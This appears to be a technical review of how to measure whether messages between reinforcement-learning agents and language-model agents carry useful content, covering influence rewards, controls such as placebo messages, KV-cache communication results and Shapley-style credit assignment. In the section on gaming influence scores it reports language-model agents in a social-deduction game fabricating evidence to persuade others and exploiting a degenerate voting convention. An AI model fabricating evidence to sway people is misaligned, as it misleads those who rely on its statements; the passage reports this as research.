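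Eccles and colleagues found no benefit from the same kind of reward. In the simpler of their two games, a speaker and a listener each saw a handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to give the sum of the two digits. In the other, Treasure Hunt, a finder could see which of several tunnels held a treasure but couldn't reach it, and a collector could reach it but had to search for it. The table gives the share of 50 training runs in which the agents did clearly better than agents without communication.

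| What training encouraged | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0% | 28% |
| The speaker's influence | 0% | no significant gain in reward |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Signalling and listening | 100% | 94% |

Eccles and colleagues explain that the failure occurs because, for a given listener, the most influential way of sending symbols does not depend on the digit the speaker sees. For example, if the fixer obeys every symbol, a scout that picks "a" or "b" at random has as much influence as one that reports the fault. Rewarding influence therefore gives the scout no reason to prefer reporting.

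### Training the receiver to listen

The method that worked for listeners changes the listener's own training. At each step, it compares the listener's action probabilities with an estimate of what they would be without any messages, and trains the listener to widen the gap. Eccles and colleagues measured this gap as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, because they found it more stable than the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

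They warn that most ways of responding to messages are harmful, especially while the sender still has no useful code. Like the reward for signalling, the listening method is meant only to get the channel into use. Once the listener reacts differently to different symbols, the speaker can discover which symbols lead to a reward. Consistent with this, the speaker's potential gain from the channel rose first with the listening method, and the listener's rose later.

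Other researchers have continued to train for influence. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) used a variant of CIC to train the listener. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), the sender learned to predict how its world would change, keep its messages coherent, and influence the receiver. Without the influence objective, the agents needed almost twice as many interactions to reach the same performance in new environments. Their final performance was also significantly worse in the more random environments.

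*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) has agents act in turn, each seeing the messages of those before it. It rewards the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the receiver's policy with the message and its policy without one. This can give very different numbers from a comparison with the receiver's average response. Suppose a fixer picks the wrench 99% of the time without a message, but always picks the wrench after "a" and the other tool after "b". Then "a" has an influence of log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 bits, and "b" has log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits. If the symbols are equally common, the average is 3.3 bits, although a choice between two tools can carry at most 1 bit of information.

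Some training meant to improve coordination rewards only signalling. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a predictor to recover the senders' own actions from their messages. Without it, agents learned more slowly in three of five sets of tasks and performed worse in a fourth. But a receiver could ignore every message without affecting the predictor's score. Zhu and colleagues describe other methods that link messages to the receivers' decisions. An evaluator who reads that a method maximizes the mutual information between messages and actions should check whether those actions are the sender's or the receiver's.

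### Delayed effects

One-step CIC misses any response that comes after the receiver's next action. If the fixer has to walk to the machine before using a tool, its next action after either symbol is a step forward, so one-step CIC is zero. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a high CIC as necessary and sufficient for positive listening, but this holds for one-step CIC only if the receiver responds immediately.

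Eccles and colleagues extended CIC to cover all the messages sent so far:

CIC = H(a|x′) − H(a|x)

where x is everything the listener has seen, done and received, and x′ is the same history without the messages. Considering the messages together matters when they repeat each other. Suppose the scout sends its symbol three times and the fixer goes by the majority. Replacing any one symbol changes nothing, but replacing all three changes the tool.

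This version still covers only one action at a time. To see how a message affects a longer stretch of behavior, an evaluator can copy the simulation at the moment the message arrives, insert a different message into each copy, and let the copies run. Trying every message on every agent soon takes a lot of computation, so Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages that the sender might send and following only the agents near the sender for a limited time.

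Eccles and colleagues ran a test of this kind in Treasure Hunt. After 100 steps, they replaced all of the finder's messages with the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical pair, the collector then took 36 steps on average to get close to the end of that tunnel, compared with 101 when the messages were left unchanged. In the most successful pair, the time fell from 85 steps to 41. Repeating the test with a symbol for a different tunnel would show whether the collector was following the specific symbol or just reacting to a signal that had stopped changing.

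### Changes of belief

A message can change what a receiver expects without changing its immediate behavior. Lowe and colleagues count an updated belief as a response in their informal description of positive listening, but their formal definition covers only behavior. An evaluator can test for a changed belief by asking the receiver a question, because the answer is an action that the message can affect.

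Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used such questions to train language models to play a version of *Among Us*. Crewmates have to find the imposter who is killing them. They discuss what they have seen and then vote on whom to eject. Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every crewmate whom it would vote for, and the answers don't affect the game.

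The speaker's reward is the change in the total probability that living crewmates assign to the true imposter. If three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 after it, the speaker earns 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. Nothing else happens in the game between the two measurements, so the message probably caused the change. A stricter test would also send an irrelevant message of the same length, to check whether the crewmates change their minds after any message.

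Sarkar and colleagues separately trained the crewmates to listen by rewarding them for naming the true imposter whenever the program prompted them. This training accounted for most of the improvement over agents that learned only from winning and losing. Adding the reward for speaking helped relatively little, because crewmates that had learned to listen were already sharing their suspicions.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also trained the two skills separately in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. In the game *Avalon*, training raised one model's accuracy at identifying each player's side from about 55% to 78%. Models also learned to sway other players' votes, but this depended more on how the reward was defined. It worked when the reward measured the specific effect the speaker was supposed to have. The accuracy figures don't isolate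 the response to messages, because the models could also see players' votes and what had happened in the game.

A receiver may believe a message and still not act on it. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes three points at which useful information can be lost: the sender may leave it out of the message, the receiver may fail to take it in, or the receiver may take it in and still choose the wrong action. A fixer fails at the third point if it answers "screwdriver" when asked which tool the message calls for, then picks up the wrench. The paper recommends replaying the same recorded message to different receivers, so that any difference in their responses must come from the receivers themselves. Asking each receiver what it believes helps to show whether it misread the message or failed to act on it.

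### Gaming an influence score

Agents rewarded for influence may earn that reward in ways that have little to do with communicating. One example involves the fixer that picks the wrench 99% of the time without a message. If influence means the difference from that behavior, an honest scout earns an average of 3.3 bits per round. A scout that always sends "b" earns 6.6 bits, even though the fixer then picks the right tool only half the time. The fixer should eventually learn to ignore this scout, as Jaques and colleagues argue, but only if it keeps learning and its own reward comes from the repairs.

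The speaking reward in *Among Us* is harder to exploit, because agents receive it only for moving listeners' beliefs toward the truth. But Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever would best persuade the others to vote for the true imposter. The listeners ended up with more accurate beliefs about who the imposter was, but false beliefs about what had happened. An evaluator who checked only their beliefs about the imposter would count this as a success.

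Listening can also be risky. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support what others said, and the imposter sometimes took advantage of this by accusing someone else. Eccles and colleagues warn that both signalling and listening can make an agent easier to exploit when interests conflict.

When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, the crewmates also sometimes learned to win without discussion, by staying silent and voting out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. Against imposters that hadn't adapted, they won nearly every game. An intervention test that replaced a silent turn with an ordinary sentence would have found a large change in the votes, even though the crewmates weren't telling each other anything about what they had seen. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this convention by including one crewmate that didn't learn along with the others and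 so couldn't adopt it. After training, an evaluator can expose such a convention by pairing the agents with others they didn't train with.

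## The effectiveness level: whether the message improves results

A message can change the receiver's behavior for the worse, as it does for the fixer that reads the code backwards. An evaluator who finds a change therefore still has to check whether it improves results.

The usual test compares the team's reward with and without a channel. Lowe and colleagues recommend always reporting this comparison, because agents that earn more reward with a channel must be using it in some way. They think it is less suitable for comparing two training methods, since one team may earn more only because it has learned to act better.

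### Two ways to take the channel away

An evaluator can remove the messages from agents that trained with them, or train new agents without a channel, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose the fixer can open the machine and see the fault for itself, which reduces its reward by 0.2. With the scout's symbols, it doesn't need to look and earns 1. A fixer that trains without a channel learns to look and earns 0.8, so the channel appears to be worth 0.2. But a fixer that trained with the symbols never learned to look. If the evaluator removes them, it guesses and earns 0.5, so the channel appears to be worth 0.5.

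Both figures are correct. A designer deciding whether to build a channel needs the first. The second measures how much an existing team depends on its messages.

Comparing a team with one trained without a channel can also hide communication. Lowe and colleagues point out that agents without a channel may earn a similar reward by settling on a convention. For example, two agents that must meet at one of two doors can learn to always go to the left one. With a channel, one agent may instead name a door and the other may go there. Both teams always meet, so the comparison shows no gain, even though the messages decide where the second team meets.

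Removing messages at test time gives the receiver unfamiliar inputs, a problem that also affects tests of positive listening. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, show how large the resulting error can be. They tested a system in which one language model passes its KV cache to another. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, the receiver solved 79.2% of a set of school mathematics problems when it got the cache for the same problem, 80.3% when it got the cache from a different problem, and about 1% when every number in the cache was replaced with zero. An evaluator who ran only the zeroing test would wrongly conclude that the message was essential.

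### When a perfect message does not help

In *Latent Telepathy*, Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) used both kinds of test on simulated robots. A navigator has to reach a goal through one of two corridors, and a hazard blocks one of them at random. Only a stationary scout can see which. The scout sends the 64 numbers that its vision network computes from its camera image, and the navigator learns how to use them from reward alone.

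Navigators trained with these messages chose the clear corridor in 99.7% of episodes, compared with 49.6% for those trained with an empty message of the same size. Wang and colleagues then replaced the messages to trained navigators with zeros, random noise or a real message from another episode, and performance fell to about chance each time. Both tests gave similar results because the part of the navigator that chooses the corridor receives no other information about the hazard.

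In a simpler grid version, the navigators could see whether the corridor was blocked if they went close enough. Corrupting the messages ruined 10 of the 12 successful policies. The other two had learned to go and look, then turn back if necessary. Their high scores therefore didn't show that they needed the channel, even though they had trained with it.

The robots also illustrate the opposite error. When the navigators first had to steer by continuously adjusting their speed, messages did not improve results in any of six training set-ups. Wang and colleagues replaced the scout's message with a perfect one, a single bit that identified the blocked corridor. With this message, the navigators chose correctly in 44% of episodes in one run and 53% in another, compared with 51% without a message.

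The cause was how the navigators explored. To reach the other corridor, a navigator had to keep steering sideways for about 30 steps, which random variation almost never produced. In a test of 128 episodes with close to the normal amount of variation, a navigator never entered the other corridor, so training could not teach it when to go there. Wang and colleagues then let the navigator choose a corridor once per episode and left the steering to a separate controller, and the messages worked. An evaluator who finds no gain from a channel should try a perfect hand-made message before concluding that the learned one is useless.

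### Four messages for the same receiver

A message from another case is a familiar kind of input, but it lacks the relevant content. Zhang and Emu built a fuller set of tests around this substitution. They hold the receiver's prompt, network and decoding settings fixed and give it one of four things:

- the current message, which the sender produced for the problem at hand
- no message
- a message that the sender produced for another problem in the same test set, of about the same length
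- a message that the receiver produced for itself, using the same amount of computation as the sender

They define five measures. Two compare the receiver's predicted probabilities for the next token, and two compare its accuracy.

| Measure | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling (PS) | the current message, and whether the sender's own answer is right | information in the message about the sender |
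| Positive listening (PL) | predictions with the current message and with none | whether having a message changes the predictions |
| Causal influence of communication (CIC) | predictions with the current message and with another problem's | whether it matters which message arrives |
| Content-attributable gain (CAG) | accuracy with the current message, minus accuracy with another problem's | the value of content about this problem |
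| Self-substitution gap (SSG) | accuracy with the current message, minus accuracy with the receiver's own | the value of having another agent produce the message |

Zhang and Emu's CIC differs from the mutual information that Lowe and colleagues gave the same name. It is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities are from their average. Suppose the fixer always obeys the tool code. A message from another repair is the same symbol half the time, which gives a divergence of 0, and the other symbol half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, while the mutual information is 1 bit if the two symbols have equal weight. Scores from the two versions therefore should not be compared.

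CAG and SSG can also differ. This fixer earns 1 with the scout's symbol. It earns 0.5 with no symbol, with a symbol from another repair, or with a symbol it makes up itself, so CAG and SSG are both 0.5. Now suppose the fixer can identify the fault by itself, but only if it first writes itself a note. It earns 1 with its own note, so SSG drops to zero while CAG stays at 0.5. The scout's message has useful content, but the fixer can produce that content without the scout.

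### Splitting the overall effect

Let U be the receiver's average accuracy with each kind of message. The overall effect of the channel is then the sum of two parts:

U(current) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(current) − U(other)]

The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message about another problem, and the second is CAG. Zhang and Emu applied this to LatentMAS, a system in which language models pass KV caches down a chain and only the last model writes an answer. They used Qwen3 models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The effects are in percentage points.

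| Benchmark | Model | Problems | Runs of each problem | Overall effect | Another problem's message | CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
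| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, the 4B model did about as well with the channel as without it. Receiving a message about another problem lowered its accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing that message with one about the right problem raised accuracy by 5.17 points. The 95% confidence intervals for both changes exclude zero. The relevant content only made up for most of the harm of receiving a message, so a positive CAG does not show that a channel is worth having.

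On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, or nine of the 60 problems, in a single run. More than half of this gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The interval for the rest of the gain, CAG, runs from 0.42 to 12.50, so the message's content probably helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

Both parts changed direction on GSM8K with the 8B model, which might suggest that larger models use messages differently, but the evidence is weak because it rests on 60 problems. Zhang and Emu counted a value as small enough to ignore if its interval lay entirely within 1 point of zero, and none of the GSM8K and MATH-500 values for CAG and SSG met this criterion. An interval that includes zero may only mean that the test was too small.

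Large changes in the receiver's predictions were not reliably accompanied by better answers. Zhang and Emu measured PL and CIC on the first token the receiver wrote. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where these values were small, and large values on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge did not imply a gain. One likely reason is that a long solution can begin with the same word whatever its final answer is.

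### Useful content without a second agent

The 4B model's CAG of 5.17 points on GSM8K does not establish that the sender helped, because the receiver did 2 points better with a message it had produced itself. The interval for this difference includes zero, so the self-generated message may not have been better, but there is no sign that a second agent was necessary. This is less surprising in LatentMAS than it would be with the scout and the fixer, because its agents are copies of one model with different instructions, and all of them can see the problem.

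The results on MATH-500 were different. For the 4B model, SSG and CAG were both 6.67 points, though the interval for SSG includes zero. For the 8B model, SSG was 10 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00, while CAG was only 1.88. The overall effect was also 10 points, so the 8B model did no better with its own message than with none. Yet a sender's message about another problem raised its accuracy by 8.13 points, so something about the sender's messages apparently helped regardless of which problem they were about. However, there were only 40 problems, so a difference of 10 points amounts to four problems.

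### A larger test of the same system

Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS with 500 problems and five runs for most of the same combinations. The table gives the receiver's accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | No message | Another problem's message | Current message | CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.36 | 89.24 | 90.76 | +1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.64 | 88.08 | 88.28 | +0.20 |
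| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.04 | 93.68 | 93.68 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.64 | 96.96 | 96.60 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA (medicine) | 64.20 | 74.80 | 75.20 | +0.40 |

For the 4B model on GSM8K, the overall effect is −1.60, which splits into −3.12 and +1.52. The signs match Zhang and Emu's, but both parts are much smaller. For the 8B model, CAG is zero, with a 90% interval from −0.98 to +0.98. Zhang and Emu's negative value was therefore probably due to chance, although the two tests used different problems and Cheng and colleagues' test had only one hand-off between agents.

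To show that an effect is small and not just undetected, Cheng and colleagues set in advance a margin of 2.8 points, the average gain over text messages that LatentMAS's developers claim. CAG was reliably within this margin in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, including two with a 14B model. In the two combinations with Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no benefit from the right message but could not rule out a benefit larger than the margin.

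The MedQA row shows that a large gain can have little to do with a message's content. The receiver's accuracy rose by 11 points with the right cache, and 10.6 of those points remained with a cache from another question. This was partly because a cache changed the format of the receiver's answers. The scoring program could not read 554 of 2,500 answers without a message, compared with 34 with the right cache. Here too, using a zeroed cache as the baseline would have misled an evaluator, because it gave 60.5% accuracy, 3.7 points lower than no cache.

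Putting a latent message into a model can also make its results worse, whatever the message contains. Cheng and colleagues had one model review another's answers to 200 problems. Without a latent message, the reviewer corrected one more answer than it made wrong. With a message carrying the sender's information, it made 36 more answers wrong than it corrected, and with either a shuffled message or random token embeddings, it made 46 more wrong than it corrected.

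### When only the sender has the facts

A CAG near zero could mean that the receiver did not need the message or that the channel failed to carry its content. To tell these apart, Cheng and colleagues designed a task that requires the message. The sender sees four made-up names, each paired with a made-up code word. The receiver sees only one code word and must choose which of the four names is paired with it.

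Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it had the right cache, but got about 24%, close to guessing, when the cache contained an irrelevant list in the same format. The channel could therefore carry content, so a broken channel does not explain the zeros on ordinary benchmarks. When Cheng and colleagues also gave the receiver the list as text, it answered every question correctly even with the wrong cache.

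The irrelevant list is a placebo message, and it is a better control here than a message from another example. With another example's list, the receiver got only 11% right, because it often answered from the wrong list. The right content raised accuracy by 89 points over that control, but by 76 points over the placebo. The 13-point difference is harm done by the wrong message, which CAG includes in the value of the right one.

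The same problem affects *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. In its test on science questions, each of two agents had one of the two facts needed, and a message from another question was worse than no message. With the correct messages, the receiver got 80.8% right. CAG was 34 points, but the channel raised accuracy by only 8.2 points. *LatBridge* (2026), a method for replacing models in systems that exchange latent messages, also notes that a mismatched message and no message can give different results. Replacing all the message states with ones from another problem reduced average accuracy on competition mathematics from 22.7% to 0.4%.

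The value of a channel also depends on when the agents use it. In *Hidden Messages*, a single exchange just before the answer gave 87.8% on the science questions, 7 points more than four rounds did. In another task, one agent knew which code to look up and the other had the table of codes. A request and a reply gave 100%, while a single late exchange gave 10.8%, because the agent with the table did not know which code to look up. A test with only one schedule could have underrated either channel.

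### The gains claimed for latent communication

Developers of latent methods report better accuracy and faster answers. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, in which each agent feeds its own hidden states back into itself for a number of steps instead of writing tokens, then passes on its KV cache. When the agents worked in a chain, the reported accuracy was on average 14.6% higher than a single model's and 2.8% higher than that of agents exchanging text. The system also ran about four times as fast as the text version and produced 70.8% fewer tokens.

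A fair baseline for a message is the same receiver without it. Much of LatentMAS's reported gain over a single model may depend on how that model was set up. Zou and colleagues report that on GSM8K a single 8B model scored 81.1% and LatentMAS scored 93.8%. In Cheng and colleagues' test, LatentMAS scored 93.7%, but its last agent scored 93.0% without any message. That agent kept its usual instructions, which differ from the single model's. Cheng and colleagues also took their problems from GSM8K's training set, which the model may have memorized, so the two baselines are not strictly comparable.

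Zou and colleagues also proved that a receiver produces the same output whether it is given the transferred cache or the sender's output directly. This shows that the cache delivers the content as well as direct input does, but not that the receiver needed the content.

Sending a KV cache can take less time than sending text even if the receiver doesn't use what the cache contains, so saving time doesn't show that the message improves results. If the receiver does as well alone, sending no message may be faster still. On GSM8K with the 8B model, Zou and colleagues' runs took 1,739 seconds with text messages, 543 with latent messages and 449 with a single model.

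In *Cache-to-Cache* (C2C), Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) let two different models read the same input and trained a small network to merge the sender's KV cache into the receiver's. They report average accuracy 6.4–14.2% higher than that of the individual models and about 3.1–5.4% higher than with text messages, at 2.5 times the speed. Because the merging network learned from 500,000 training examples, a comparison with the untrained receiver cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the sender's knowledge and how much from that training. As a control, an evaluator could train the same network to merge the receiver's cache with a second copy of itself.

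Cheng and colleagues ran their name-and-code task on a released version of C2C. The receiver got 23.0% right with the correct cache and 22.7% with one from another example. When it had the list as text, it got almost everything right. They don't conclude that C2C's reported gains are false. Their test used one pair of models and required the sender to transfer private facts, whereas Fu and colleagues trained C2C's network on inputs that both models could read. A third system, KVComm, sends only some of the cache's layers. In the same task, its receiver got 31.6% right with the correct cache and 22.6% with the wrong one, so some content got through, but far less than in LatentMAS.

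*Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that blending the caches of two models, without any training, improves the receiver and can beat both models. Blending in a cache from a different problem would show how much of that improvement comes from the sender's content.

### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained with an empty channel of the same size | The team could have learned to do as well without messages | A convention can earn the same reward, which hides real communication |
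| The same receiver with no message | The gain comes from the receiver's instructions or ability | The receiver may never have worked without a message |
| A message from another example | Any well-formed message would have helped as much | Wrong content can do harm, which makes the right content look more valuable |
| A placebo message with irrelevant content in the same format | The right message looks good only because the substitute misled the receiver | It is hard to construct when the sender knows nothing that the receiver lacks |
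| A message the receiver produces itself with equal computation | The gain comes from extra computation or from what the receiver already knew | The receiver may be worse at producing messages than at using them |
| A perfect hand-made message | The learned message lacks the necessary information | Success with a perfect message does not show that the learned one is good |
| A task in which only the sender has the facts | A zero result on other tasks means that the channel carries nothing | A channel that works here may add nothing where the receiver can manage alone |
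| An equivalence test with a margin set in advance | The test was too small to detect an effect | The conclusion depends on the margin |

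## Measuring the value of a single message

Comparing performance with and without the channel averages over all the messages, which can hide large effects of individual messages. When a scout using the fault code sent messages to a fixer that had learned the tool code, the messages brought no overall gain because two effects canceled out. For fault 1, the symbol "a" raised the fixer's chance of picking the right tool from 0.5 to 1, and for fault 2, the symbol "b" lowered it from 0.5 to 0.

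To see them, an evaluator has to value each message separately. If P is the set of messages that the receiver gets, the value of message m is

V(m) = E[success with P] − E[success with P without m]

where E is an average over repeated runs. Here "a" is worth +0.5 and "b" is worth −0.5. For a fixer that had learned the fault code, "b" would be worth +0.5, so a symbol has no value apart from its receiver. The value also depends on what else is in P.

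### Copies and halves

Suppose two scouts see the fault and each sends the fixer the right symbol in the tool code. The fixer earns 1 if it receives at least one symbol and 0.5 if it receives neither. Removing one symbol doesn't change what the fixer earns, so each has a removal value of zero, although the two together are worth 0.5. An evaluator who deleted every message with a removal value of zero would delete both.

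Removal values can also add up to more than the messages are worth together. Suppose the machine has two warning lights, and the wrench is right if both are on or both are off. Each scout sees one light and reports it. One report alone is no help, so each has a removal value of 0.5. These add up to 1, but the two messages together are worth only 0.5.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids both problems. It adds the messages one at a time, notes how much each one raises expected success when it is added, and averages over all possible orders. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the simplest case, with two language model agents and so only two orders. If v is the expected success with a given set of messages, message 1 gets

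½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

| | Two copies | Two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Success with both messages | 1 | 1 |
| Success with either one alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removal value of each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values always add up to the joint value of the messages, here 0.5. They are the same in both columns, though, so they don't show that the fixer can do without one copy but needs both halves. Shapley values are suited to dividing credit among messages. Removal values are better for deciding which messages to delete, as long as the evaluator measures them again after each deletion.

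Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, valued whole agents instead of messages and found redundancy in a set of office tasks, where adding a second agent with the same role brought no gain. Removal gave most of the team nearly zero importance, while Shapley values credited agents for what they added to smaller teams. The two rankings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.50 on these tasks. Averaged over all four sets of tasks, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers changed the agents. Removal also requires testing fewer set-ups. With five messages, it takes six, while computing Shapley values exactly takes 32.

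### Replaying the receiver

In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured removal values for text messages between language models to find out whether a message that proposes a wrong answer can still help its receiver.

In their system, five agents work on a problem from different angles without seeing one another's work. Each writes a message with its proposed answer, then its approach, its key idea and a point for others to check. A sixth agent, the integrator, reads the problem and all five messages and writes its own answer. Its instructions include a warning that the proposals may be wrong. Yang and colleagues ran this on 1,000 problems from five benchmarks, once with Gemma (a 31-billion-parameter model from Google) in every role and once with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

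They saved the messages and then reran only the integrator. Each problem had five rounds of seven runs, two with all five messages and five with one message missing. The two runs with identical input measured noise. The integrator always used the setting that is supposed to make a model's output repeatable, but one of these two runs was right and the other wrong in 2.1% of rounds for Gemma and 7.3% for gpt-oss. A single changed answer after removing a message is therefore weak evidence that the message mattered.

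Yang and colleagues counted a message as helpful if the 95% interval for its average effect lay entirely above zero. Some messages will pass this test by chance, so the researchers shuffled the outcomes within each round to estimate how many. Among Gemma's messages with wrong answers, about 48 more counted as helpful than chance would produce. A benefit shared by the whole set of messages could explain about 34 of these, leaving only 14 to attribute to differences between individual messages.

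They then retested 73 of Gemma's helpful wrong-answer messages with 20 new rounds each, and 34 passed individually. Applying the same test to control messages gave an upper limit of 11.4 to 20.8 expected false passes, depending on how they scored the controls. On average, the effects were about a third as large as in the original replay. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because selecting the messages with the largest measured effects also selects those whose effects were inflated by chance.

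A message might help just by making the prompt longer, so Yang and colleagues also tried replacing messages with a placebo, neutral text with the same number of words. For the wrong-answer messages that had originally helped, removal lowered the success rate by 25.5 percentage points, while replacement with neutral text lowered it by 20.0 points, with an interval from 7.6 to 32.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from the messages' content, and about 5.5 points came from having some text there.

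The grading could also have been at fault, since a right answer marked wrong would look like a useful error. Two researchers checked 25 of these answers without seeing the automatic grades. They agreed that 22 were wrong and disagreed about the other three.

### The rolling problem

In one problem from the study, the agents had to calculate how much thinner a steel mill can make a slab in a single pass. The rolls are 450 mm in diameter and the angle at which they can grip the slab is 10 degrees. The accepted answers range from 6.60 to 7.40 mm. All five agents got it wrong, proposing 3.45, 17.45, 1.73, 11.03 and 39.67 mm.

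The message that proposed 1.73 mm also included a formula, the radius times the square of the tangent of the angle. For a radius of 225 mm, the formula gives 225 × 0.1763² ≈ 7.00 mm, an accepted answer that does not appear in the message. In the new runs, the integrator was right in 13 of 40 attempts with all five messages and in 0 of 20 without this one, so the message's value was 0.325 − 0 = +0.325.

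The message that proposed 39.67 mm had the opposite effect. Without it, the integrator was right 19 times out of 20, so the message's value is 0.325 − 0.95 = −0.625. An answer checker would have given both messages the same mark.

Yang and colleagues chose this example because it shows effects in both directions, so it isn't typical. They also removed whole messages, so the result doesn't prove that the formula was what helped. A further test could delete only the formula. Another could remove the useful message after the harmful one is gone, since its value may differ then. In the Gemma runs as a whole, the effect of removing two messages differed from the sum of their separate effects by more than noise would explain.

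### Where the evidence is weaker

The results for gpt-oss were much weaker. Its count of helpful wrong-answer messages was only 3.6 above chance, with an interval that included zero. In the retest, 3 of 23 messages passed, barely above the 2.89 that might pass falsely. For two of those three, the effect came mainly from answers that hit the length limit.

Even for Gemma, the retest result depends on one benchmark. Without SciBench, a set of college science problems, 19 messages passed, which is below the strictest upper limit on expected false passes, 22.7. The message format also matters, because the agents made more mistakes when they had to state an answer before reasoning. On problems that Gemma could solve alone, 52.0% of proposals were wrong in this format, compared with 32.5% when the agents reasoned first. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether wrong answers are also useful when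 the agents reason first.

Knowing which messages are right is usually enough to decide what to remove. The researchers compared a rule that used each message's replay results with one that used only which answers were correct and the average effect on success of removing a right or a wrong one. The first rule was 1.61 points more accurate. About 89% of that difference came from problems on which all five proposals were wrong, so correctness couldn't be used to choose between them. In 256 of the 262 sets that mixed right and wrong proposals, the two rules did equally well.

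Nobody has yet found a practical way to spot useful errors before running the receiver. Using replay to choose which message to remove beat random removal by 2.56 points, but it requires the correct answer and dozens of extra runs per problem. Yang and colleagues also tried a trained ranking model, a language model as judge, agreement among the answers, the senders' stated confidence, and message length. None of these clearly beat random removal across the two model families.

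What the integrator borrowed from messages did not distinguish helpful ones from harmful ones either. Distinctive numbers from a message's reasoning appeared in the integrator's answer more often when the message was present, by 12.4 points for helpful wrong-answer messages and 12.5 for harmful ones.

### Turning message value into a training signal

When a team earns one reward at the end of a task, ordinary reinforcement learning may give every message in the run the same credit, including those that did harm. Researchers call the problem of how to divide the reward "credit assignment". Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found only two that assigned rewards or credit to individual messages. One of the two estimated what would have happened with a different message.

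The simplest method rewards a sender with the removal value of its message. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) approximates the Shapley value by removing one agent at a time, because the exact value takes too much computation for a large system. If two scouts send the same message, this approximation gives both of them zero, so neither has an incentive to keep sending. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using full Shapley shares as training signals. It also warns against treating everything after a mistake as worthless, because a later agent may be repairing it.

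A designer also has to decide what to compare the message with. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) trained agents that each saw a scene from a different viewpoint and described it to a listener. The researchers tried both withholding a speaker's message and replacing it with another message from the same speaker, and report that the choice between these mattered more than any other they made.

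The scout example shows why the two comparisons differ. Suppose the scout is still learning and sends the right tool symbol 75% of the time to a fixer that always obeys. Compared with silence, which earns 0.5, a right symbol is worth +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. Compared with the scout's average message, which earns 0.75, they are worth +0.25 and −0.75. Once the scout is always right, it has nothing left to learn, and its symbol is worth zero compared with its average message. The symbol is still worth +0.5 compared with silence because the fixer still needs it.

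Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, proved more generally that comparing with silence instead of the average message shifts the credit of every message the agent could have sent at that moment by the same amount, which is 0.25 here. The ranking of those messages stays the same, but the shift varies between moments, which distorts comparisons between agents.

### Predicting an outcome or running it

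Both comparisons require a counterfactual, the result the team would have had with a different message. Training methods have usually predicted it with a critic, a network that learns from past runs to estimate the reward. This makes sense for a robot, because nobody can restore the physical world exactly. But a team of language models that communicates through text can often restart from any point, if the program has recorded everything the later agents read.

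Chen, Sun and colleagues use this fact in a method they call C3:

1. Go back to the moment before an agent wrote a message.
2. Have the agent write several alternatives from the same context.
3. Insert each alternative and let the later agents finish the task, several times if possible.
4. Credit each alternative with its average reward minus the average reward of the others.

If four alternatives earn 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average, the first gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

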